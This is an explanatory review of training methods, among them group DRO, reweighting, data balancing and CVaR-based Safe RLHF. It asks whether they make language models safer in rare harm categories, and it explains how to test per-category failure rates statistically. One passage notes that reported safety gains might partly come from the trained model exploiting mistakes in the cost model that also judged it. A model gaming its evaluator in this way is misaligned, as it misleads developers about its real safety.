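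Long responses create a similar problem, because the loss sums over tokens. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 per token on 15-token refusals and on 150-token supportive replies to messages about self-harm. The total losses are 1.5 and 15, so group DRO would treat the self-harm category as ten times worse even though the model predicts both kinds of response equally well. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this difference, but not the effect of bad labels.

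One way to address this weakness is to compare the model's loss on each category with another model's loss on the same category. *DoReMi* (2023) did this to choose the mix of text for pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training. It starts with a small reference model, then trains a second small model with group DRO. The weights depend on the second model's excess loss, the amount by which its loss exceeds the reference model's. The algorithm calculates this for each token, replaces negative values with zero and averages the results over each domain's tokens. Developers then use the resulting weights to train a larger model.

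Suppose that a reference model has losses of 0.15, 0.1 and 1.15 on the three categories. The excess losses are 0.05, 0.3 and 0.05. Ten updates with $\eta = 0.5$ give weights of 0.18, 0.64 and 0.18, compared with 0.01, 0.02 and 0.98 without subtracting the reference losses. Most of the weight goes to the second category, which has the most room for improvement relative to the reference. *DoReMi* also mixes a small equal share into the weights after each update so that no domain's weight falls to zero.

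The correction depends on the quality of the reference model, which is a serious limitation for rare safety categories. A reference from average-loss training may fit the same 50 self-harm examples poorly. If its loss on them is 2, a second model with the same loss would show no excess, so the category would get no extra weight even though it needs it. A reference trained on balanced data might avoid this, but it could also memorize the 50 examples and set a target loss that no model can match on new ones. The safest comparison would probably use held-out examples.

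### Preferences from different groups of people

Much of a language model's later training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimization, a common method, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It measures both changes against a frozen copy of the model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

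$$-\log \sigma(\beta h), \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ is a constant. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) apply group DRO to this loss.

The frozen copy gives groups a fairer start than ordinary losses do. At the beginning of training $h$ is zero for every pair, so all groups start with the same loss of about 0.69. The weights then depend on how quickly each group's loss falls. A group's loss can still stay high if its preferences contradict each other.

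To limit the damage that this could do to other groups, Ramesh and colleagues propose a version of group robust preference optimization that combines the average and worst-case losses:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g + \chi \max_g L_g$$

The parameter $\chi$ runs from 0, which gives a weighted average with fixed weights $\mu_g$, to 1, which gives pure group DRO. For losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2 with equal $\mu_g$, the average is 0.6 and the worst case is 1.2, so $\chi = 0.5$ gives an objective of 0.9. Each group gets at least a sixth of the total weight, however high the worst group's loss is. With 20 equally weighted safety categories and the same $\chi$, each category would get at least 2.5%, and the worst could get up to 52.5%. Ramesh and colleagues leave open how to choose $\chi$.

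The main experiment used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. Each prompt named the country, the preferred answer was the one most people there had chosen, and the rejected answer was a random alternative. The researchers trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, with group DRO and, for comparison, with identity preference optimization, an ordinary method that uses a squared loss. Over five runs, group DRO gave a lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-performing country, and narrowed the gap between countries. The paper shows these results in graphs and gives no table of figures.

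The method put more weight on the two countries where performance was worst before preference training. If the numbering in the graphs follows the paper's list of countries, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of the five countries, so the method may have been correcting for difficulty more than for rarity.

This experiment also shows how much the choice of $\eta$ depends on the scale of the loss. The squared loss started at 2,500, and the researchers set $\eta$ to 0.0000005. The algorithm samples each group in proportion to its size and divides the group's loss by that share to compensate, which multiplies China's loss by about 8. With these settings, one update changes a country's weight by about 1% or less. With an $\eta$ of 0.5, one update would put nearly all the weight on one country.

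Ramesh and colleagues compared group DRO with inverse-size weights in simulations with two groups, 300 preference pairs and 20 runs per setting. When one group was four times as large as the other but equally hard to learn, group DRO did slightly better or about the same. When the groups were equal in size but differed in difficulty, the inverse-size weights were equal and so had no effect, while group DRO usually lowered the worst-case loss. In one set-up, the squared-loss version of group DRO overfitted and chose worse actions than ordinary training did, despite its lower worst-case loss.

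These results suggest trying fixed weights first if rarity is the only problem. Group DRO helps more when categories also differ in difficulty. But the groups in these experiments were countries and simulated populations, not safety categories. Ramesh and colleagues suggest using the method for topics such as helpful and harmful requests, but they don't test this. *TPO* (2026) develops a hierarchical form of robust preference optimization, but it too addresses differences between users and between deployment settings.

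### Difficulty groups in reasoning

Reinforcement learning works differently, because the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied group DRO to this kind of training in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, using about 14,100 maths problems. They sorted the problems into ten groups by how often the model had recently found a correct answer in eight attempts. Problems moved between groups as the model improved, so nobody had to label them.

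The baseline was group relative policy optimization, a common algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt and makes the better ones more likely. The "group" in its name refers to this set of answers, not to the groups in group DRO.

Panaganti and colleagues also changed how the weights build up. They keep a running average of each group's recent loss, $S_g$, and set the group's weight in proportion to $\exp(\eta S_g)$. With steady losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2 and an $\eta$ of 0.5, the weights would stay at 0.27, 0.29 and 0.44, whereas the third group's weight climbs to 0.98 when every update multiplies the last. A group that can't improve therefore gets extra weight, but only up to a limit.

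These weights correspond to a softened version of the worst-group objective:

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log\sum_{g=1}^{B} e^{\eta L_g(\theta)}$$

This is at least the worst group's loss and exceeds it by at most $(\log B)/\eta$, where $B$ is the number of groups. A large $\eta$ makes it nearly the same as the original objective, and a small one spreads the weight more evenly. The researchers used an $\eta$ of 0.65 and capped the multiplier at 15.

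They also tested a second method, which leaves the weights alone and changes how many answers the model writes for each problem. The average stays at four answers per problem, but groups whose training signal varies most get more. Their analysis suggests making the number of answers proportional to the square root of the variance, so a group with four times the variance would get twice as many.

Both methods beat the baseline on all three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each model solved at least once in eight attempts.

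| Model size (parameters) | Baseline | Group weights | Reallocated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

These are averages from the best checkpoint of each run, which may overstate the performance of all the methods somewhat. A smaller experiment on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, measured the worst group directly. On the first attempt, the baseline solved 33.9% of that group's problems, a simpler form of group DRO solved 37.7%, and the smoothed version solved 39.6%. The simpler form concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, while the smoothed version spread its weight across about 24.

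Early in training, the extra weight favoured problems with higher success rates than the typical one in the dataset, so it didn't simply go to the problems the model failed most often. This makes sense because the baseline algorithm learns by comparing answers to the same problem. If all the answers are wrong, none is better than the others, and the model learns nothing from them. The same would happen in a safety category where every sampled answer breaks the rule, so a larger weight alone might not help.

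Difficulty groups are also a poor substitute for safety categories. A group of hard prompts could mix privacy, fraud and self-harm, and its average performance could improve while the model still handled self-harm prompts badly. Panaganti and colleagues leave safety objectives and tests under distribution shift to future work.

### Controlling the worst outcomes without categories

Another approach considers individual responses instead of groups. Safe RLHF, an established method of safety training, uses one model to score how helpful a response is and another to score how harmful it is. It then trains the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average harm score below a limit. But the average can stay low even when a few responses are very harmful. If 98 responses out of 100 have a harm score of 0 and two have a score of 50, the average is 1, the same as if every response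 scored 1.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace the average with a family of measures called spectral risk measures. These sort the costs from lowest to highest and then take a weighted average:

$$\rho_w = \int_0^1 w(u)\, Q(u)\, du$$

where $Q(u)$ is the cost that a fraction $u$ of responses don't exceed, and $w(u)$ is the weight at that point. Equal weights give the ordinary average. Putting all the weight on the worst 5% gives a measure known as conditional value at risk, or CVaR. In the example above, CVaR is 20 for the model with two disasters and 1 for the model with uniform costs.

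During training, the method compares the sorted costs of the new model with those of the model it started from. It adds up the weighted gaps wherever the new model's cost is lower and requires the total to reach a set level. Gaps in the other direction don't reduce the total, so a model could in principle meet the requirement and still have higher costs at some points in the sorted order. Chittepu and colleagues report that these opposite gaps typically shrink towards zero by the end of training.

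The researchers tested seven weightings on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with BeaverTails, a public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harm. The starting model gave safe responses 55% of the time, and ordinary Safe RLHF raised this to 93%. CVaR reached 97%, and four other weightings that emphasize high costs reached 94% to 96%. Equal weights reached 92%, and a weighting that focuses on a single point in the cost distribution reached 88%. The cost model used in training also judged the responses, so some of the gains could come from exploiting its mistakes.

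GPT-4o-mini, an independent judge, compared the models on HarmBench prompts, which were not used in training. It judged the CVaR model less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts and more harmful on 24.9%, with ties on the rest. The model trained with exponential weighting did better: it was less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.0% and more harmful on 19.9%. On BeaverTails, the CVaR model had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF and scored as less helpful, while the exponential weighting model was about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

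These methods avoid problems with category labels, such as wrong tags, overlaps and disagreements about boundaries, but they can miss a rare category entirely. Suppose that self-harm makes up 0.5% of prompts and the model fails on all of them at a cost of 5, while 6% of all responses are failures in other categories at a cost of 20. The worst 5% of responses then all come from other categories, so CVaR gives the self-harm failures no weight. The result also depends on the cost model, which may have learned about self-harm from only a few examples.

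*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) offers some evidence that the benefits can extend across types of harm. It trained language models with two objectives that emphasize the worst outcomes, one of them CVaR. On a set of severe prompts, these models had the highest scores on the paper's robustness measure in several categories, including privacy violations, human trafficking, sexual content and violence. This is encouraging for developers without reliable labels, but the results don't show whether categories with little training data gained as much as common ones.

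## Why do weights often lose their effect in large networks?

Upsampling, loss reweighting and group DRO all change how much each category contributes to the training loss, so they have little effect once the loss in every category is close to zero. A large network can often reach that point by fitting every training example almost perfectly. Multiplying a loss of 0.001 by ten gives 0.01, which is still too small to change the model much.

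Small models don't have this problem because they can't fit every training example. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) gives the example of fitting a straight line to data from a curve. The line must miss some points, and the weights determine which ones. A network that can pass through every point doesn't face this trade-off. Sagawa and colleagues add that a model with zero training loss is optimal for both the average and the worst-group loss on the training data, yet it may do badly on new examples from a rare category.

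### Why different weights can lead to the same classifier

Suppose a safety classifier sorts prompts by a single number $x$. A common example, which it should label safe, has $x = -1$, and a rare example, which it should label unsafe, has $x = 1$. The classifier gives each prompt a score of $ax + c$ and labels it unsafe if the score is positive, so the boundary between the labels is at $x = -c/a$.

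An example's margin is how far its score lies on the correct side of zero, which is $a - c$ for the common example and $a + c$ for the rare one. The standard classification loss, the logistic loss, is close to $e^{-\text{margin}}$ when margins are large. With a weight of $w$ on the rare example, the total loss is therefore about

$$e^{-(a-c)} + w\,e^{-(a+c)}$$

For any given slope $a$, this is smallest when $c = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln w$, which puts the boundary at $-\ln w/(2a)$. With equal weights, the boundary is halfway between the two examples. A larger weight moves it towards the common example, but the shift shrinks as the slope grows:

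| Slope $a$ | Boundary, weight 1 | Boundary, weight 10 | Boundary, weight 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | −0.23 | −0.69 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.12 | −0.35 |
| 50 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.07 |

Once the classifier gets both examples right, a steeper slope always lowers the loss, so the slope keeps growing during training. The boundary therefore drifts back to the midpoint regardless of the weight.

This drift is slow because each training step raises the slope $a$ by an amount roughly proportional to $e^{-a}$. Going from a slope of 5 to 10 takes about 150 times as many steps as reaching 5 did. A weight can therefore keep affecting the classifier long after the classifier labels every training example correctly.

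The same thing happens with many examples and features, provided that a straight boundary separates the two classes. Training then approaches the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest examples on either side, as Soudry and colleagues proved in 2017. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formally analyzes what this means for weighted training. The widest-gap boundary depends only on where the examples are, so multiplying an example's loss doesn't move it. Removing one of the nearest examples, however, can move it.

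### What happens in real networks

Byrd and Lipton tested whether weights also lose their effect in nonlinear networks. They trained an image classifier on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs for 1,000 epochs, using 17 weightings that ranged from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. By the end, there was no clear relationship between the two. On average, 82% of the weightings agreed on a test image's label, compared with 78% of runs that differed only in their random starting point. Flipping 5% of the training labels made little difference, since the network could fit the wrong labels too.

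The researchers then fine-tuned BERT to decide whether two sentences have the same meaning. The effect of the weights faded here too, but with the more extreme weights the model's predictions took over 100 epochs to stabilize. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, so in ordinary use the weights would still affect the model.

An L2 penalty, which raises the loss as parameters grow, preserved some of the weights' effect by limiting the slope. If the penalty holds the slope at 5 in the example above, a weight of 10 keeps the boundary at −0.23. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, doesn't limit the size of the parameters and didn't preserve the effect.

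Byrd and Lipton found this remedy awkward because a weight's effect then depends on the strength of the penalty, and it isn't clear how to choose one to suit the other. They also removed part of one class from the training data, which changed the network's predictions, and loss weights did not correct the imbalance.

Sagawa and colleagues looked at accuracy on the worst group, which is closer to what a safety developer cares about. Besides the photographs of birds and faces, they used MultiNLI, where a model must decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" often signal a contradiction in this data, so a model that relies on them does badly when the second sentence contains "never" but follows from the first. Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs are like this.

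The table shows accuracy on the worst group of test examples, in percent.

| Training | Dataset | Average-loss training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the model fits the data | Birds | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| | Faces | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| | Sentence pairs | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong L2 penalty | Birds | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| | Faces | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Birds | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| | Faces | 25.0 | 88.3 |
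| | Sentence pairs | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Without extra regularization (anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely), group DRO made almost no difference on faces and sentence pairs. It helped by 17 points on birds, even though the models trained with and without it had both fit the worst group's training examples perfectly, so weights don't always lose their effect completely. The strong penalties used for extra regularization were 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual setting.

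The lower rows of the table exaggerate group DRO's advantage, because average-loss training lost accuracy on the worst group once the model could no longer fit every training example. When the researchers tuned each method separately, group DRO led average-loss training by 28 points on birds, 41 on faces and 11 on sentence pairs, which are the gains of roughly 10 to 40 points for which the paper is known. Balanced upsampling, also tuned, came within 6 points of group DRO on the photographs, but on sentence pairs it reached only 64.8%, slightly below average-loss training.

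A stronger L2 penalty didn't help BERT on the sentence pairs, so the whole gain there depended on early stopping. This result is the most relevant to language models because the other two datasets contain photographs. Researchers still combine group DRO with strong regularization. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) used an unusually large penalty on parameter size to limit overfitting to minority groups, some of which had only eight training examples.

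### A proof that includes group DRO

Group DRO changes its weights during training, so proofs about fixed weights don't cover it. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for any method that gives each example a weight at each step and trains on the weighted loss.

A simple example is a linear model with more parameters than examples, trained with squared loss. Each example moves the parameters along one fixed direction, set by its input, and its weight affects only how far they move. With three parameters and two examples, training can move the parameters only within a plane. If the two inputs point in different directions, exactly one point in that plane fits both examples, so any weighting that brings the loss to zero ends there, though the route may differ.

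Zhai and colleagues illustrate this with a 784-parameter linear model trained on six images of handwritten digits (five zeros and a one). Average-loss training, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

They extend the proof to neural networks under strong assumptions. The network must be fully connected and extremely wide, which makes it behave almost like a linear model during training. The learning rate must be small, training must continue indefinitely, and each example's weight must settle at a value above zero. Group DRO can meet this last condition when every loss falls quickly to zero, because the multiplier $\exp(\eta\ell)$ approaches 1 and the weights stop changing. Discarding examples doesn't meet it, because their weights are zero. That fits Byrd and Lipton's finding that removing data had a lasting effect.

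A small L2 penalty does little to restore the weights' effect. Under the squared loss, if a very wide network can still reach a training loss below $\epsilon$ with the penalty, its predictions differ from those of unpenalized average-loss training by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. To make a real difference, the penalty must noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. This is consistent with Sagawa and colleagues' results on faces, where the penalty that made group DRO work also lowered its average training accuracy from 100% to 95%.

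Real networks have limited width and developers stop training at some point, so developers can't use the proof to predict when weights will stop working. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They also argue that early stopping isn't a general solution, because even with early stopping the methods often fail to beat average-loss training in real applications.

One alternative is to change the loss. If the loss in the earlier example were $1/\text{margin}$ instead of $e^{-\text{margin}}$, a weight of 10 would keep the boundary at about −0.52 however steep the slope became, so the weight would have a permanent effect. The cited result for this kind of loss concerns linear classifiers, so it may not carry over to language models.

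### Balancing the data instead

If the effect of weights fades but the effect of discarding data doesn't, balancing the data might work as well as group DRO. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared seven methods on datasets of birds, faces, sentence pairs and toxic comments. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 combinations of settings and ran each combination five times. The table shows averages over the four datasets for average-loss training and the three methods that use group labels.

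| Method | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Change with weak regularization (points) | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 73.5 | −9.4 | 39 |
| Upsampling | 78.4 | −12.0 | 33 |
| Discarding | 78.8 | −1.5 | 5 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | −10.3 | 39 |

Weak regularization here means a small L2 penalty and no early stopping. Only discarding data remained effective without stronger regularization, as we would expect if discarding data, unlike weighting it, changes the final solution.

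Group DRO's lead comes entirely from the sentence pairs, where it scored 78.0% and no other method reached 70%. On the other three datasets, group DRO and upsampling both averaged 81.3% and discarding averaged 82.2%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too coarse for the sentence pairs, because words like "never" are a misleading clue in only a small part of the data.

All of these results depend on having held-out examples from every group to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Using average accuracy for these choices instead lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method, which is more than any gap between methods in the table.

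Later work also suggests that the balance of the data matters. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) retrained only the final layer of networks on held-out data, varying the ratio of minority to majority examples while keeping the total amount of data constant. Worst-group accuracy closely followed the ratio.

However, balancing by repetition can fail badly if training goes on too long. The collapse that LaBonte and colleagues saw on toxic comments also happened on faces, where one class was nearly six times as common as the other, but not on birds, where the ratio was 3.3 to 1. They used standard settings and trained on faces for about three times as many steps as usual. This helps explain why Idrissi and colleagues, who tuned their settings extensively, got good results from upsampling.

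LaBonte and colleagues discarded images from the larger class to balance the two classes. This removed many of their few pictures of land birds over water, because nothing protected small groups within that class. Idrissi and colleagues had a similar problem on toxic comments, where discarding by class gave a worst-group accuracy of 51.2%, compared with 61.3% for average-loss training and 71.8% for discarding by group.

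LaBonte and colleagues' mixture of discarding and upsampling reduces both risks. In the running case of 20 safety categories, a developer could cut each large category from about 524 examples to 150 and keep all 50 self-harm examples, leaving 2,900 examples in total. Sampling the categories equally would then show the model each self-harm example about three times per epoch, compared with ten under full upsampling.

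Part of this reduction comes from the shorter epoch. Over the same number of training steps, the self-harm examples would appear as often as before, but the common examples would repeat more. The model would see each self-harm example three times as often as a common one, down from 10.5 times. This approach would discard 71% of the data, including any unusual cases in it.

On birds, the best mixture kept a 2 to 1 ratio and reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.1%, against 79.9% for upsampling. On faces, full discarding beat the mixture. Lowering the sampling rate without discarding anything did worse than the mixture, so the discarding itself seems to matter. Accuracy on the worse of the two classes was enough to pick the best method and ratio, without group labels. That would help a developer who has broad categories but no labels for the subtopics within them.

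### Does this happen in language models?

A language model usually finishes safety training with substantial loss on its common examples, because a response can be worded in many acceptable ways. Kopiczko and colleagues trained models on long worked answers and measured how often a model's top prediction for the next token matched the training data. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the match rate was 76% after one epoch, 79% after two, 92% after eight and 100% after 32. The rate depended mainly on the number of epochs and hardly at all on the number of examples. They report that the developers of Olmo 3 fine-tuned for two epochs and those of DeepSeek-R1 for two or three. After so few epochs, weights should still have an effect, although models may memorize short, standard refusals sooner than long reasoning.

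Direct evidence shows that weights can keep their effect in large networks, though the effect isn't always good. *STaR-DRO* (2026) applied standard group DRO to four sizes of Llama, Meta's language model, on a task of assigning codes to text. Group DRO improved the 70-billion-parameter model but lowered the F1 of the three smaller ones by an average of 1.9 points on the main codes and 1.6 on the sub-codes. The paper attributes the drop to noisy weight updates and weight spread over too many groups.

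The greater danger for a rare safety category is that the model memorizes its examples while still learning the common categories. In one of Li and colleagues' translation experiments, the model overfit Romanian before it had finished learning French.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how many times an email address or phone number must appear in fine-tuning data before a model can reproduce it. They added 1 to 50 copies of each of 800 addresses and numbers to a fine-tuning set and trained four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on it for three epochs. They then gave each model the text that came before an address or number and checked whether the model produced that address or number.

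With ten copies over three epochs, a model trains on each item 30 times, the same as a self-harm example under full upsampling in the running case. With ten copies, Gemma-2-2B reproduced 88% of the items and Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 64%. The newer Gemma-3-1B reproduced almost none with ten copies and 62% with 50. To rule out differences between items, the researchers also trained Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 items with different numbers of copies. It reproduced none of them with one copy, 36% with five, 90% with ten and 98% with 50.

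Limiting the size of each example's gradient reduced recall at ten copies from 88% to 41% in Gemma-2-2B, but raised recall at 50 copies from 62% to 83% in Gemma-3-1B, so it isn't a dependable fix. Adding random noise as well prevented all recall in these tests, but greatly reduced accuracy on other tasks.

Memorization can also be selective. *FictionalQA* (2025) fine-tuned models on made-up documents mixed with ordinary web text. The models learned to complete the training documents word for word but could complete almost nothing from similar documents kept out of training.

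But a model can learn a general safety rule, such as giving supportive replies, whereas it can produce a phone number only by memorizing it. Memorizing the 50 examples might even help it learn the rule. Kopiczko and colleagues found that scores on reasoning tests improved until the model had nearly memorized its training data, even as its loss on held-out answers rose. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* also reports a tolerance for 64 repetitions, which suggests that heavy repetition need not hurt.

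Weights therefore probably still work during the first few passes over safety data but lose their effect on rare examples after dozens of repetitions. This is an inference, since none of these experiments trained a model to follow safety rules. The same should apply to training on preferred and rejected answers, because direct preference optimization uses a logistic loss. If the model can separate every pair in a rare category, the loss on those pairs approaches zero and a larger weight makes little difference.

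Group DRO could then make the problem worse. Suppose the model has memorized the self-harm examples and has a training loss of 0.05 on them, compared with 0.8 on the common categories, but its loss on new self-harm prompts is 2. Group DRO sets its weights using only training losses, so it would move weight away from self-harm. The adjustment for small categories, with $C = 2$, would raise the self-harm loss to only 0.33, still well below the others. Setting the weights from held-out losses would avoid this, if the developer can spare enough examples.

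## Do these methods make language models safer in rare categories?

No study published by early December 2026 seems to have directly tested whether these methods make models that write replies safer in rare categories. A direct test would train a model twice on the same safety data, once with extra weight on rare categories and once without, and compare how often each version fails in each category. Two studies from 2025 come close. One picked safety examples evenly across harm categories, and the other applied group DRO to safety training. Both methods reduced average harm, but neither study gives results by category. The closest comparison is a 2026 experiment on a small Polish safety classifier, where reweighting had mixed effects.

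Developers who care about rare categories would also need to read worst-category performance carefully, because in a small test that number is usually bad by chance.

### How bad the worst category looks by chance

SORRY-Bench, the test by Xie and colleagues, has 44 categories with ten prompts in each. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time in every one of them, so that no category is really worse than any other. The number of failures in a category, $X$, then follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of three or more is

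$$P(X \ge 3) = 1 - \sum_{j=0}^{2} \binom{10}{j}\, 0.1^{j}\, 0.9^{10-j} = 1 - (0.349 + 0.387 + 0.194) = 0.070$$

Suppose a model's true failure rate is 10% in each of 44 categories, and each category is tested 10 times. Each category has a 93% chance of showing a failure rate below 30%, but the chance that all 44 do is only 0.93^44, or about 4%. So there is a 96% chance that at least one category shows a failure rate of 30% or more. The probability of four or more failures is 0.0128 for each category, which gives a 43% chance that at least one shows a rate of 40% or more. On average, the worst category shows a failure rate of about 35%, three and a half times the true rate.

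This can make a useless method look effective. Suppose the developer finds the worst category, gives it more weight, retrains the model and tests that category again on ten new prompts. If the retraining changed nothing, the expected failure rate on the new prompts is still 10%, so the category appears to improve from 35% to 10%.

Small tests also miss categories that really are weak. Suppose one category has a true failure rate of 30% and the other 43 have a true rate of 10%. If each category is tested with ten prompts, the weak one has the highest measured failure rate, without a tie, only about 27% of the time.

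Measures of the spread between categories have a similar problem. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that many common measures exaggerate the differences between small groups, even when a model does equally well on all of them. In the SORRY-Bench example, chance alone gives the 44 scores a standard deviation of about 9.5 percentage points. The paper provides a corrected estimator and recommends against the usual practice of dropping small groups, which here would remove the rare categories.

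Some gaps between groups are much too large to be due to chance. *Safety Is Not Universal* collected 615,454 responses from 14 models, or about 2,700 per model for each of 16 minority groups if the responses were spread evenly. Within a single model, the rate of resisting attacks differed by up to 42% between groups. A single category for identity-based hate would average out these differences, so worst-category performance also depends on how finely the developer divides the categories.

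### What a sound test needs

Using more prompts per category solves much of the problem. The table varies the number of prompts while holding the number of categories at 44 and the true failure rate at 10%. The last column gives the 95% interval for a single category with an observed failure rate of 10%.

| Prompts per category | Chance that some category shows at least 20% failures | 95% interval for one category |
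|---|---|---|
| 10 | over 99.9% | 2% to 40% |
| 50 | 66% | 4% to 21% |
| 100 | 8% | 6% to 17% |
| 200 | under 0.1% | 7% to 15% |

These are Wilson intervals. For an observed failure rate $\hat p$ in $n$ prompts, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian alternative over the usual error bars, which rely on an approximation for large samples. In their simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% error bars contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When a model has no failures in a test, the usual error bar has a width of zero, as if the model could never fail. With no failures in ten prompts, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 28%. Bowyer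 and colleagues also advise treating each sub-task of a large benchmark separately, since a test of 440 prompts may consist of 44 sub-tasks with ten prompts each.

A developer who checks 44 categories must also allow for the number of checks. Three failures in ten prompts give an interval of 11% to 60%, which just excludes the true rate of 10%, but about three of the 44 categories will have at least three failures by chance. To keep the risk of any false alarm below 5%, the developer should conclude that a category's failure rate is above 10% only if the model fails at least six of its ten prompts. A category would need a true failure rate of about two thirds to have an 80% chance of producing that many failures.

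Comparing two models takes even more data. Suppose reweighting cuts the failure rate on self-harm from 20% to 10%. The developer needs about 200 self-harm prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, or about 425 if self-harm is one of 44 categories being tested. Naming the category of interest before the test roughly halves the number of prompts needed. Giving both models the same prompts usually reduces it further, because some prompts are hard for both.

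Rewording old prompts adds less information than writing new ones. Xie and colleagues rewrote each of their prompts in 20 ways, such as with slang, misspellings or translations. That raises the total to 210 prompts per category, but they contain only ten different requests. If a model's failures on two versions of the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the 210 prompts give about as much information as 19 independent ones.

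Most safety tests use a language model to judge whether a response was harmful, and the judge's mistakes are another source of error. If the judge mistakes 10% of good replies about self-harm for harmful ones, and only 2% of good replies elsewhere, self-harm will look worse however many prompts the test has. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that statistical tests on uncorrected judge scores give too many false positives. For yes-or-no scores, close agreement between the judge and people reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

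Arawjo recommends having people label a random sample of the responses and using the difference between their labels and the judge's to correct the result. Suppose the judge finds failures in 20% of 200 responses. In a random sample of 50 of them, the judge finds failures in 22% and people find failures in 14%. The simplest correction subtracts the 8-point difference from 20%, which gives an estimate of 12%. Arawjo's software requires at least 50 responses and 15 human labels for this. Applying those minimums to each of 44 categories would require 2,200 responses and 660 human labels.

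The developer should also keep two sets of test prompts. The first is for finding weak categories and choosing settings such as the weights and the number of epochs. The second should stay unused until the final test, because the chosen settings can score well on the first set partly by luck. Both versions of the model need the same amount of tuning. Repeating the training with different random seeds shows how much the results vary from run to run, which can't be measured by adding more prompts.

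Recent papers vary a lot in how well they meet these standards. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) used 200 prompts in each of seven harm categories and repeated its main test with three seeds. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, its method resisted 89.0% of prompts about violence and 98.5% of sexual ones, and the Wilson intervals don't overlap. The test was large enough to detect this difference between categories, but the results aren't evidence about reweighting, because the method steers the model's internal activity while it answers.

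By contrast, *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports attack success rates in 22 categories for WildGuard, a safety classifier, before fine-tuning, after it, and with a method meant to protect it. The overall rates were 9.2%, 17.1% and 3.6%, respectively. For harassment, the rate was 6.2% all three times, which fits one success in 16 attempts. The paper attributes the unchanged rate to the sample size.

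### Choosing safety examples evenly

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its safety training, and developers often mix in safety examples to prevent this. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested which examples to add. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples from a pool of 2,483.

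Behaviour-aware sampling selects safety examples by the response's behaviour as well as the type of harm. A language model assigned each example to one or more harm categories. A classifier then recorded whether the instruction was harmful and whether the response was a refusal. In a preliminary test that used 50 examples of one kind at a time, refusals of harmful instructions reduced harm the most.

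The table compares three ways of choosing safety examples. A separate model scored the responses to 700 harmful prompts on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). With no safety examples, the average score was 2.37.

| Safety examples added | Random choice | Equal numbers per category | Equal numbers per category, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.59 |
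| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

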